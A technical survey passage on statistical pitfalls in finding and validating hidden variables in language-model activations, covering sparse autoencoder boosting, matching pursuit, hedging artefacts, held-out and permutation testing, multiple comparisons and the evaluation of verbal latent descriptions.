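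The assumption that noise is uncorrelated across entries also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two entries have independent noise with variances of 1 and 3. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the noise in the two new entries has a covariance of magnitude 1. Only noise with the same variance in every direction stays uncorrelated under every rotation. The layers of a transformer read the residual stream through matrices, which give no obvious reason to prefer the recorded coordinates. When the tetrad products differ, the cause could be a second variable or correlated noise, and we can't tell which from the covariances alone.

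### Components, factors and independent sources

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the residual varies most, then the next most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on. It needs no model of the noise. In the earlier example, quoted speech contributed 1.44 of a residual variance of 20. If the other 18.56 were spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, each dimension would have a variance of about 0.008, and the first component would point almost exactly along quoted speech.

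However, PCA returns a first component even when there is no structure to find. On 10,000 samples of pure noise with equal variance in each of 2,304 dimensions, the first component appears to have about 2.2 times the average variance, but this excess disappears on new samples. PCA also doesn't distinguish variance shared between entries from variance confined to one entry. If the four entries in the tetrad example each have a variance of 1, their most variable direction has a variance of about 2. If a fifth entry, unrelated to the others, has a variance of 3, the first component consists of that entry alone.

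Factor analysis avoids this second problem by modelling the private variance of each entry. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, define it as

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x) = WW^\top + \Psi$$

where $z$ holds a few unrelated factors and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. With a single factor, $W$ is one column and this is the one-variable model above. The noisy fifth entry would go into $\Psi$ and leave the factor alone. With several factors, the covariances determine the space they span but not the individual axes, and researchers usually choose the number of factors by validation on held-out inputs.

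A variable may also matter only in certain contexts. If it has a variance of 1 on 1% of inputs and is absent elsewhere, it contributes only about 0.01 to the overall variance, and a single global fit could miss it. Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 factor models to whole activations, rather than residuals, from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each factor model covered one region of activation space and had its own centre and ten factors. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token *National*, where the factors tracked how the word was used. Others covered broad themes such as films or emotions. The same approach could find a local variable in a residual, but finding interpretable factors wouldn't confirm the model's assumption that the noise is diagonal.

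PCA and factor analysis use only covariances, while independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shapes of the distributions. ICA first rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and the axes are uncorrelated, which leaves no further information in the covariances. It then rotates the axes to make the values along them look as little like a bell curve as possible, because mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. A common measure of the difference from a bell curve is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve. A variable that is on for a tenth of inputs, like quoted speech, has an excess kurtosis of about 5.1. An equal mixture of two such independent variables has only about 2.6, so the rotation can separate them.

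ICA requires the variables to be independent, and at most one can be Gaussian. Its standard form also allows no more variables than dimensions. Quoted speech and first-person pronouns are clearly not independent, and superposition involves more variables than dimensions.

### Adding latents

Using a wider sparse dictionary replaces the limit on the number of variables with an assumption of sparsity. A researcher trains an SAE with more latents and looks for one with no counterpart in the old dictionary. But a new latent isn't always a new variable. According to Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that some latents in larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lacked, while others refine features the smaller ones already had.

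Adding latents to an SAE also changes the old ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, then trained the extended SAEs and unextended copies on the same additional 250 million tokens. The old latents in the extended SAEs moved away from their counterparts in the copies, and the change lay more along the new latents than along random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536.

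In one case, a single added latent responded to stylesheet (CSS) code in web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. So an existing latent had already contained part of the missing variable. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. An SAE with too few latents reduces its error by mixing part of a missing feature into the latent of a correlated one.

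### Training a second dictionary on the errors

To keep the old latents exactly as they are, a researcher can freeze the first SAE and fit only what it gets wrong. Koriagin and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, SAE Boost, in July 2025. A second SAE reads the activation $x$ and tries to output the first one's residual:

$$\hat e = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\big), \qquad x \approx \mathrm{Sae}(x) + \hat e$$

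Its decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. In the experiments it had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token during training. The researchers used a general SAE of their own for Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 50 active latents per token, and a public one from Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained a separate second SAE for each domain on 1 billion tokens of chemistry texts, Russian web pages or United Nations debates. On test texts from the same domains, it raised the variance explained and lowered the loss of the language model when the reconstruction replaced the activation:

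| Domain | Model | Variance explained | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.208 → 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.716 → 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.538 → 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.464 → 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.350 → 2.240 |

Apart from Japanese, which the researchers tested only on Qwen, the gain was largest for Russian on Qwen, where the first SAE had done worst. Japanese improved even more, from 0.348 to 0.695. With enough training, the second SAEs changed scores on general text by less than 1%, but those trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained there by up to 31%.

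Koriagin and colleagues also compared SAE Boost with adding 1,024 latents to the first SAE and training only those. On Qwen, the extended SAE explained slightly more variance than SAE Boost on chemistry (0.726 against 0.716) and Russian (0.741 against 0.725), and the same amount on UN debates. But it used more latents per token, 71 against 62 on Russian, and did slightly worse on general text. They suspect that the extended SAE's new latents compete with the old ones. Fitting the residual separately therefore kept the code sparser but didn't explain more of the missing variance.

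The gains do not show that every new latent stands for a missing feature. A second SAE that reads $x$ can also lower the error by compensating for old latents whose values are too small. Koriagin and colleagues found that their new latents were less similar to the old ones than the extended SAE's new latents were, which is evidence against simple rescaling. For example, the old latents nearest to a new one for hydrogen chemistry concerned personal relationships, uses of compounds and synthetic processes. Verbal descriptions predicted where latents would be active somewhat better for the new latents (mean score 0.75) than for the old ones (0.67). However, this comparison is weak because the researchers scored the new latents on chemistry texts and the old ones on general web text.

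Boosting repeats this procedure several times. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained eight SAEs in sequence, each on the residual left by the ones before it. Each later SAE takes this residual as input, whereas the second SAE in SAE Boost takes the original activation. On 7 million held-out tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the eight SAEs together explained 99.5% of the variance, averaged over coordinates. A single SAE with the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity explained 94.8%. This result is consistent with the error floor discussed earlier, because that floor applies to a fixed number of active latents per token and each round of boosting adds more.

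Gadgil and colleagues chose a first SAE that explained close to 90%. Seven further rounds cut the unexplained share from 10% to 0.5%, which works out to removing about 35% of the remaining error per round. That looks more like a long tail of structure than one missing variable.

The later SAEs also found narrower concepts. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, an example latent from the first SAE responded to programming terms in general, while one from the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". When the researchers used a single latent to detect the language of European Parliament texts, boosting reached 92.0% accuracy, below the 94.2% of the large single SAE. With two latents, boosting reached 96.3%. The researchers suggest that the best single latent may be too specific to work well on test texts. Reconstruction generalised to new tokens in these experiments,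 but an individual latent may still mean something different on new texts.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, subtracts one direction at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around it. On each token, the residual $r$ starts out as the whole activation. At each step, the encoder picks the dictionary direction $d$ with the largest projection on the current residual and subtracts that projection:

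$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d^\top r_t)\,d$$

The new residual is perpendicular to $d$, and its squared length is less than the old residual's by the square of the projection, so more steps never increase the error. Every step uses the same dictionary, whereas each round of boosting learns a new one.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. Suppose a token has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 2.25 and 1.25, so that the activation is (3, 1). The activation's projection is 3 on the first direction and 2.6 on the second, so the encoder picks the first feature and gives it a value of 3. This is too high, because 0.75 of it comes from the second feature. The residual is now (0, 1), and fitting the second feature to it gives a value of 0.8 instead of 1.25. This leaves a residual of (−0.48, 0.36), although the two features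 at their true values account for the activation exactly.

If the dictionary has a third direction near this remainder, the encoder will use it next whenever the two features occur together with similar values. A researcher could easily mistake this for a third variable. Some versions of the encoder can partly correct the error. The version in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) picks the direction with the largest projection regardless of sign, so with only these two directions it would next reduce the first value by 0.48.

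Costa and colleagues designed their SAE for hierarchies in which broad and specific features have perpendicular directions. They tested it on artificial data with 20 features, nine of which could occur only with a broader one. Of the four designs tested, only theirs recovered the relations both within and between levels, as long as features at the same level didn't overlap too much. It also explained more variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity on four vision models. Costa and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that it may capture some of the nonlinear error other SAEs leave behind, because its choice of each later feature depends nonlinearly on the activation through the features chosen earlier.

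A larger artificial test makes that reading doubtful. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) put 16,384 known features into 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. The researchers then varied the overlap between features by changing the number of dimensions between 1,536 and 256. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. They conclude that matching pursuit was fitting the accidental overlaps between features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that on real language models too, choosing latents in sequence has improved reconstruction but not the detection of known properties from a few latents.

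### When the first model's mistakes look like variables

Hedging can produce apparent variables in a similar way. In one toy model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. We can call them "dog" and "labrador", as in the earlier example, since the second could occur only with the first, and did so a fifth of the time. The latent should have pointed along "dog" alone, but it also had a "labrador" component about a quarter as large as its "dog" component.

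Suppose we freeze this SAE and look at its errors, writing "dog" as (1, 0) and "labrador" as (0, 1). The latent's direction is about (0.97, 0.24), and we take its value to be the activation's projection onto that direction. For a dog that isn't a labrador, the activation is (1, 0) and the residual is about (0.06, −0.24). For a labrador, the activation is (1, 1) and the residual is about (−0.18, 0.71). These residuals lie on one line but point in opposite directions, so an SAE whose latents can't take negative values needs two latents to fit both.

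The latent that responds to labradors is close to right, since its direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the true one. The other responds to every dog that isn't a labrador, and only cancels the bit of "labrador" that the first SAE wrongly added for every dog. A researcher could easily describe this second latent and might well conclude that the network represents "dog of another breed". It would also look quite specific, because other animals wouldn't trigger it.

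Testing on held-out inputs doesn't reveal this kind of mistake. The first SAE is frozen, so it makes the same error on every new text about dogs, and the second SAE corrects it each time. The same direction recurs in the residual, and in this example the rank-one model fits the residual perfectly.

One check is to unfreeze the first SAE and train both parts together on the original activations. If the new latent was compensating for a hedged one, its activity should fade as the old latent loses the misplaced component. In the toy models where the two features were only correlated, a full-width SAE trained from the start learned both directions correctly. With a strict hierarchy like this one, joint training causes a different error, called absorption, in which the "dog" latent stops firing on labradors and the "labrador" latent includes the whole "dog" direction as well as its own. If the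 apparent variable disappears under joint training, it was probably an artefact of fitting in sequence, but the remaining latents may still not match the network's features.

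## What must be held out

Testing on new texts cannot expose an error that a frozen dictionary makes on every text. It can expose many other false variables, if the new texts differ in the right way from those that suggested the variable. Suppose a researcher uses 20 novels to find a direction in the residual that seems to track quoted speech. The direction might instead track the style of those novels, or fiction in general. New tokens from the same novels would reveal neither mistake. New novels could reveal the first, and court transcripts could reveal both.

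| Held out | Claim it tests | A false variable that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The fit isn't a fluke of particular tokens | One that tracks a document's author or topic |
| Whole documents | The variable recurs in new texts from the same source | One that tracks the genre |
| Prompt templates | The variable doesn't depend on one form of words | One that tracks a subject common to all the templates |
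| Domains | The variable means the same thing in other kinds of text | One that tracks something that accompanies it in every domain tested |
| Coordinates of the activation | Several entries of the vector share the variable | One that comes from the dictionary's own errors |

A prompt template is a sentence frame with slots to fill. If every test prompt uses the template *She said, "..."*, a variable that responds to *She said* will look like a variable for quotation. Prompts such as *"...," he whispered* would distinguish the two.

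### Fitting, choosing and testing

A researcher uses data to estimate the direction $v$, and also to pick a layer, a latent out of thousands, a threshold above which the variable counts as on, and a name. The usual safeguard is to divide the documents into three sets. The researcher fits directions on the first, chooses among the candidates on the second, and uses the third only when every decision is final.

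Data used to choose a hidden variable can't also be used to test it, because the best of many candidates scores well partly by chance. Suppose 65,536 latents have nothing to do with quotation. On 1,000 independent tokens, the strongest correlation between any of them and quotation will still be about 0.14 in absolute value. On another 1,000 tokens, the same latent's correlation will typically be within 0.03 of zero. Cross-validation, which leaves out each part of the data in turn, gives fairer scores for comparing candidates, but the winner's score is still too high because the researcher picked it for being the highest. If researchers check a test set after every revision, they gradually turn it into another set for choosing.

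### Why low error on new inputs is weak evidence

In ordinary regression, the target isn't part of the model's input, but an autoencoder has to return the same activation it receives, even on held-out tokens. Perry's 2009 Stanford thesis, *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, starts from the problem that it isn't clear what "prediction error" should mean when a method has no separate target.

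PCA shows the problem exactly. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the principal components from the fitting data, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and let $x$ be a new activation, measured from the fitting data's mean. The error after keeping $k$ components is

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j^\top x)\,v_j\Big\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j^\top x)^2$$

Each added component subtracts a square from the held-out error, so the error never rises, even if the extra components describe pure noise or were drawn at random. The error reaches zero when there are as many components as dimensions. Bro, Kjeldahl and colleagues argue in *Cross-validation of component models* (2008) that a prediction must be independent of the thing it predicts, and they found that most implementations of cross-validation for PCA broke this rule.

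Sparse dictionaries have the same weakness, although a wider SAE trained from scratch can occasionally do worse than a narrower one. For pure noise with equal variance in 2,304 dimensions, choosing the best match from 16,384 random directions for each new vector removes about 0.7% of its squared length, and choosing the best 50 removes roughly a sixth. The noise contains no hidden variables, yet the error on new inputs falls steadily as latents are added. Low held-out error shows that a dictionary hasn't merely memorised its training activations, but it doesn't show that its latents are real.

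### Hiding coordinates

The remedy is to hide some coordinates of each test activation, estimate the variable from the others, and predict the hidden ones. Suppose an activation has four coordinates that contain only independent noise, each with variance 1, and a researcher posits a variable with the direction (½, ½, ½, ½). If the researcher hides nothing and estimates the variable from all four coordinates, adding it lowers the expected squared error from 4 to 3, even though the coordinates share no structure.

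If the last two coordinates are hidden, the best estimate from the visible pair predicts that each hidden coordinate equals the visible pair's average. That average has a variance of ½, which adds to each hidden coordinate's own variance, so positing the imaginary variable raises the expected error on the hidden pair from 2 to 3. If a real variable with a variance of 2 contributes equally to all four coordinates, the same method lowers the error from 6 to 3. The test can miss weak variables, since in this small example a real one with a variance below ½ would also raise the error. With more visible coordinates, the estimate improves and the test can detect weaker variables.

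The idea is much older than sparse autoencoders. Svante Wold, a chemist, proposed in 1978 to leave out entries scattered across a data table, in four to seven groups, and to fill each group in from the rest. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, instead leave out a rectangular block, building on a method that Gabriel published in 2002. Suppose each row of the table is a token and each column is a coordinate. Reordering rows and columns so that the hidden block comes first gives

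$$X = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = B\,\big(\hat D^{(k)}\big)^{+}\, C$$

$A$ holds the hidden coordinates of the test tokens, and $B$ holds their visible coordinates. $C$ and $D$ hold the hidden and visible coordinates, respectively, of the training tokens. $\hat D^{(k)}$ is the best approximation to $D$ with $k$ components, and the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, the matrix counterpart of a reciprocal. The procedure amounts to regressing the hidden coordinates of the training tokens on the main components of their visible coordinates, then applying the fit to the test tokens.

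With two tokens and two coordinates, each block is a single number. If the rows are (3, 6) and (2, 4) and we hide the 3, the one-component prediction is 6 × 2 / 4 = 3. This is exact because one variable generates the whole table, which makes 3 × 4 equal to 6 × 2. The tetrad test applies the same equality of products to covariances. Owen and Perry prove that, in general, the prediction has no error if the whole table has exactly $k$ components and $D$ alone also has $k$.

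The prediction can be wrong when the condition on $D$ does not hold. If a table is all zeros except for a single 1 in the hidden corner, the method predicts 0 because the other entries contain no information about the 1. A variable confined to one coordinate, or one that appears only in the test documents, will also fail the test. Owen and Perry consider this caution an advantage.

Holding out small blocks tends to favour too many components, and holding out large ones too few. Hiding half the rows and half the columns worked well in simulations. An older scheme left out an entry's row and column in two separate fits and combined the results. Although neither fit used the hidden entry, the score was still unreliable because the error usually kept falling as components were added. Perry shows that block hold-outs generally give a biased estimate of the model's error, but can still select the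 right number of components if the block sizes are suitable.

These methods need some changes before they can test a sparse dictionary. An SAE's encoder takes every coordinate as input, so setting the hidden ones to zero would give it an activation unlike any in its training data. The researcher has to infer the latents from the visible coordinates alone, either with a new encoder or with a search such as matching pursuit. Testing a variable posited to explain the residual is harder still, because the residual was computed from the whole activation. If the dictionary sets one latent's value too low by $\delta$, the residual contains $\delta$ times that latent's direction across all the coordinates, and the visible half of this error predicts the hidden half perfectly. Coordinate hold-out therefore rules out variables that affect only one coordinate, but it can't distinguish a missing feature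 from a badly estimated latent, so the spurious "dog of another breed" variable would pass easily.

### Superfluous variables that predict well

Neuroscientists use the same kind of test, which they call co-smoothing, on brain recordings. They fit a model of hidden variables to many neurons recorded over repeated trials. On new trials, they infer the hidden variables from some of the neurons and predict the firing of the others. People often assume that a model that predicts them well has found the right variables.

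Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested the assumption on artificial data with a known answer. The data came from a "teacher", a hidden Markov model that cycled through four states, each with its own probability that each neuron fires. Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 "student" models, with 4 to 15 states each, on this data, and every student predicted the held-out neurons well. They then tried to decode the teacher's states from each student's states, and the reverse. The teacher's states could be decoded about equally well from every student. Decoding a student's states from the teacher's worked for some students and failed badly for others, and the co-smoothing score did little to distinguish the two groups.

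The poor students contained the true cycle plus extra states that led into it or out of it. These extra states had the same firing probabilities as real ones, so they didn't harm the predictions. In a language model, the equivalent would be an explanation with two variables that have the same direction, one for quoted speech early in a document and one for quoted speech later. It would predict hidden coordinates just as well as an explanation with a single variable, even though the distinction between early and late would not be real.

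To detect superfluous hidden variables, Dabholkar and Barak freeze the model, set aside a further group of neurons, and use only a few trials to learn how these neurons depend on the hidden variables. Superfluous variables make the estimates less accurate because they divide the scarce data. Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.3 at each of two time steps, and there are six trials. A model with one state for both steps estimates this probability from 12 observations, with a typical error of 0.13. A model with a separate state for each step has six observations per state and a typical error of 0.19. With thousands of trials, both errors would be negligible.

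Among students whose ordinary scores nearly matched the teacher's, those with unneeded states did worse on the six-trial test. For two current types of model, the few-trial score also tracked model quality on recordings from monkeys solving mazes. Nobody knows the true variables behind these recordings, so the researchers judged each model by how well its variables could be decoded from those of the other models. This evidence is weaker because it comes from one dataset, and the researchers chose the number of trials and another setting to make the scores separate the models.

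### Thousands of latents

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights. Several principal components of the model's activations correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, though according to the paper these correlations would probably not survive a correction.

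Testing every latent in a dictionary can lead to the same mistake on a larger scale. If none of the 65,536 latents is related to quotation and a researcher tests each one at the 0.05 level, about 65,536 × 0.05 ≈ 3,277 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. A latent then needs a difference of about 4.9 standard errors instead of 2, and the chance of even one false finding is at most 5%.

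A researcher who wants a list of candidates can use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false findings in the list below a chosen level, such as 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below its rank multiplied by the Bonferroni threshold, and lists every latent up to and including that one. A list of 100 latents therefore requires the hundredth p-value to be below 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. Choosing latents on separate data also reduces the problem, because a researcher who takes only one latent to the final test can use a threshold of 0.05 there.

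### Tokens from the same document

All these calculations assume correct p-values, which are hard to get from text. Tokens from the same document share an author, a topic and a style, so each adds less information than an independent token would. If any two tokens in a document have a correlation of $\rho$ in the quantity that the test averages, and there are $m$ tokens per document, then $n$ tokens carry as much information about the average as

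$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 800 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.05, the denominator is 40.95, so 100,000 tokens are worth about 2,440.

At a correlation of 0.05, a document is equivalent to at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent tokens, however long it is. Using more documents therefore helps much more than using longer ones. Taking 100 tokens from each of 1,000 documents, instead of 800 from each of 125, raises the equivalent number of independent tokens from 2,440 to about 16,800.

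Ignoring the dependence makes standard errors too small by a factor of 6.4, the square root of 40.95. A test at the 0.05 level would then have a false positive rate of about 76%. A Bonferroni correction wouldn't fix this, because if all 65,536 latents had this much dependence, nearly 29,000 unrelated ones would still pass the corrected threshold.

Dependence between tokens affects published measurements too. Engels and colleagues scored their linear maps on 97,000 tokens from 300 passages. If tokens in the same passage had a correlation of 0.05, the sample would be equivalent to about 5,700 independent tokens. Repeating a test with several dictionaries on the same tokens doesn't solve this. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens larger dictionaries reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones smaller dictionaries do, so their errors aren't independent evidence.

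### Shuffling whole documents

A permutation test avoids having to estimate the correlation. It compares the real result with results from data in which the relationship can't exist. Shuffling individual tokens would be wrong here, because it would break up the long runs that make tokens dependent and produce a comparison that is much too easy to beat. The shuffle has to move whole documents. For quoted speech, with all documents cut to the same length, it works as follows:

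1. For each latent, calculate the correlation between its value and the label "inside a quotation" over all tokens, and note its absolute value.
2. Leave the activations where they are, but give each document the complete sequence of labels from another document, chosen at random without repeats.
3. Recalculate the correlation for every latent and write down only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times. If $b$ of the recorded maxima are at least as large as a latent's real correlation, that latent's p-value is $(1+b)/1{,}000$.

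The shuffled data keep the runs in both the labels and the activations, and break only the connection between them. Recording the maximum also corrects for the number of latents, because each real correlation is compared with the largest of 65,536 chance correlations. Without recording the maximum, a p-value as small as the Bonferroni threshold would require more than 1.3 million shuffles.

The result is valid only if the documents are interchangeable when no relationship exists. If half are novels and half are software manuals, a latent that merely detects fiction will pass, because novels contain more dialogue and shuffling the whole collection also breaks the link between fiction and dialogue. Shuffling only within each genre keeps the difference between genres in the comparison. The number of documents also limits the test, since five documents have only 120 possible orders and so cannot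 give a p-value below 1/120, however many tokens they contain.

### From the same corpus to new sentences

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (September 2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues tested groups of latents on two kinds of new input. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents near the end of Llama-3-8B, and GUM, a collection of English sentences from many genres in which linguists have labeled each word with one of 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a linear classifier on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in it. They kept the smallest top-ranked group in which at least one latent was active on 95% of that category's words.

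On GUM's own test portion, which is new text from the same mixture of sources, most groups were still active on at least 95% of the right words. This test is lenient, because a group that was active on every word would score 100%. The researchers therefore also calculated a distinctiveness score, which divides a group's rate of activity on its own category by the summed rates of all 17 groups on that category. The score would be 1 if no other group were active and 0.06 if all were equally active. The average was 0.27, which, with rates around 95%, means that three or four groups were typically active on each word.

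The researchers also wrote short sentences from templates such as *I see the dog* and *There is a dog*. The right group was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of all group activations were correct. Some of the incorrect activations came from latents that respond to the first token of any text. When the researchers added a word at the beginning, these activations moved to it. The groups therefore generalise in that they keep responding to their categories, but a researcher couldn't infer a word's category from which group was active.

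Held-out sentences also share words with the fitting set, such as *of* and *the*, which occur in nearly every text. To see how much a classifier could gain from memorising individual words, Bondielli and colleagues gave each distinct word a random part of speech and trained again. Accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real categories, so memorisation could explain a good part of the result but not all of it. Testing on words absent from the fitting set would remove this advantage.

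### From one domain to another

A change of domain is a harder test. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether a question has an answer. They used SAEs with about 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They chose single latents by five-fold cross-validation on these examples and fitted a scale and an offset for each. They then tested them, without choosing again, on four other datasets:

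- IDK has passages and questions in a similar style.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage.
- A set of equations asks for results such as $n \times t$, where the value of $t$ may be missing.
- A set of celebrity questions asks the age of a person who may or may not be famous.

At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with about 0.9 for linear classifiers trained on the full activation. Several latents did well on the equations, and a few matched the linear classifier on IDK or did well on the celebrity questions, but performance on BoolQ was poor. The linear classifier failed on the celebrity questions, so uneven results aren't limited to sparse dictionaries.

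Chance can't explain the failures to transfer. Among 131,000 latents unrelated to answerability, the best would reach only about 55% accuracy by chance on 2,000 balanced examples. The chosen latents must have tracked something real in SQuAD that usually accompanied answerability there but not in every other dataset. Latents chosen on BoolQ instead transferred even worse. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with the passage from a similar example, so a latent could do well by detecting the mismatch.

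At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked on BoolQ, the equations or the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. They conclude that the standard search misses good latents. The results are also consistent with the network having no general variable for answerability, only separate ones for things like whether a name is familiar. The researchers suspect that something like this happens with celebrities. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it didn't beat the best single latent. To support the claim of a general variable, a researcher would have to choose one latent using several domains and test it on a domain not used to choose it.

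### Unusual inputs

When a variable fails in a new domain, the cause may be the dictionary, which may not have been trained on similar activations. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues measured this effect with typos in *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML, 2026). They trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple children's stories that should contain no typos, then trained L1 SAEs with 4,096 latents on its activations. The model read text one character at a time, and each typo kept the word's length, so typos couldn't change the number of tokens.

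The number of different latents active over a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than on clean text. Reconstruction error often rose too. Llama-3.1-8B also had more active latents on misspelt exam questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. Its latent count is harder to interpret because its tokens are pieces of words, so a typo can split a word into more tokens and give more latents a chance to be active.

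Suresh and colleagues call the additional latents spurious and say the model is inferring concepts that aren't in the input, but the counts alone don't establish this. In the small-model experiment, the SAE wasn't trained on typos either, so it may have needed more latents to approximate activations that its dictionary fitted badly. Some of the additional latents may also be appropriate, since a misspelt word can resemble a different word.

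In either case, a posited variable can appear to switch on in a new domain when its property is absent. Reporting the reconstruction error and the number of active latents separately for each domain helps interpret such a result. If both are close to their usual values, the variable's description is probably wrong. If both are much higher, the dictionary may no longer describe the activations well enough to test the variable.

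## Testing a verbal description on new inputs

A variable can recur on every new text and still have the wrong description, so the description needs its own test. A judge, usually a language model, is given only the description and has to predict where the variable will be active in new text.

A prediction can be wrong in two ways:

| | Latent active | Latent off |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the description** | Correct | False positive |
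| **Text doesn't fit** | Miss | Correct |

A latent described as "quoted speech" might respond to dialogue in fiction and to diary entries, but not to newspaper interviews. The description would then produce false positives on the interviews, lowering its precision, the share of predicted activations that occur. It would also miss the activations on diary entries, lowering its recall, the share of actual activations that it predicts.

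Some studies instead treat the latent as a detector of the property, which swaps precision and recall. A text that fits the description but doesn't activate the latent then counts as a miss, so the description's precision becomes the latent's recall, or *sensitivity*.

### Rare latents and balanced tests

Most latents are active on very few tokens, so researchers usually test descriptions on equal numbers of active and inactive examples. This balance can make precision look far higher than it is on ordinary text.

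Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000, and its description gives the right answer for 95% of active tokens and 95% of inactive ones. On a test with 100 of each, it correctly predicts 95 activations and wrongly predicts 5, so its precision is 95%. In a million tokens of natural text, the latent is active on 1,000 tokens, and the description predicts 950 of them. But it also predicts activity on 5% of the other 999,000 tokens, which is 49,950. Its precision is 950/50,900, or about 2%. In general,

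$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens on which the latent is active, $r$ is the description's recall, and $f$ is the share of inactive tokens on which it wrongly predicts activity.

Even a perfect score on 100 inactive examples would be inconclusive, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that error rate and 95% recall, precision on natural text would be only 3%. Reaching 50% precision would require an error rate below 0.1%.

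Precision also depends on how much text the judge classifies at a time. If the judge classifies passages of 32 tokens and the active tokens are scattered at random, about 3% of passages contain an active token. The same accuracies of 95% then give a precision of 38%.

The judge's mistakes have the same effect. If the description is perfect but the judge mislabels 5% of tokens, the measured precision on natural text is again about 2%. A researcher should check some of the flagged tokens by hand before concluding that the description is wrong.

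### Simulating activation values

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the first widely used test, called simulation. OpenAI applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation values and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's value on every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

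The strongest activations dominate the correlation between predicted and true values. Suppose the true values on six tokens are 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 1. A description that predicts the 10 but misses the 1 gets a correlation of 0.995, even though it misses half of the active tokens. A description that predicts only the 1 also misses half of them, but gets −0.10. A simulation score based on correlation therefore combines false positives and misses without showing how many of each occurred.

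*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests these descriptions more strictly. It treats each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. Among the 0.6% of neurons that were well explained according to GPT-4's own scores, precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur. Such an error counts against the description of a neuron, because the neuron is part of the network. The same error is harder to interpret for a latent, which is a product of SAE training and may itself be faulty.

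### Detection and fuzzing

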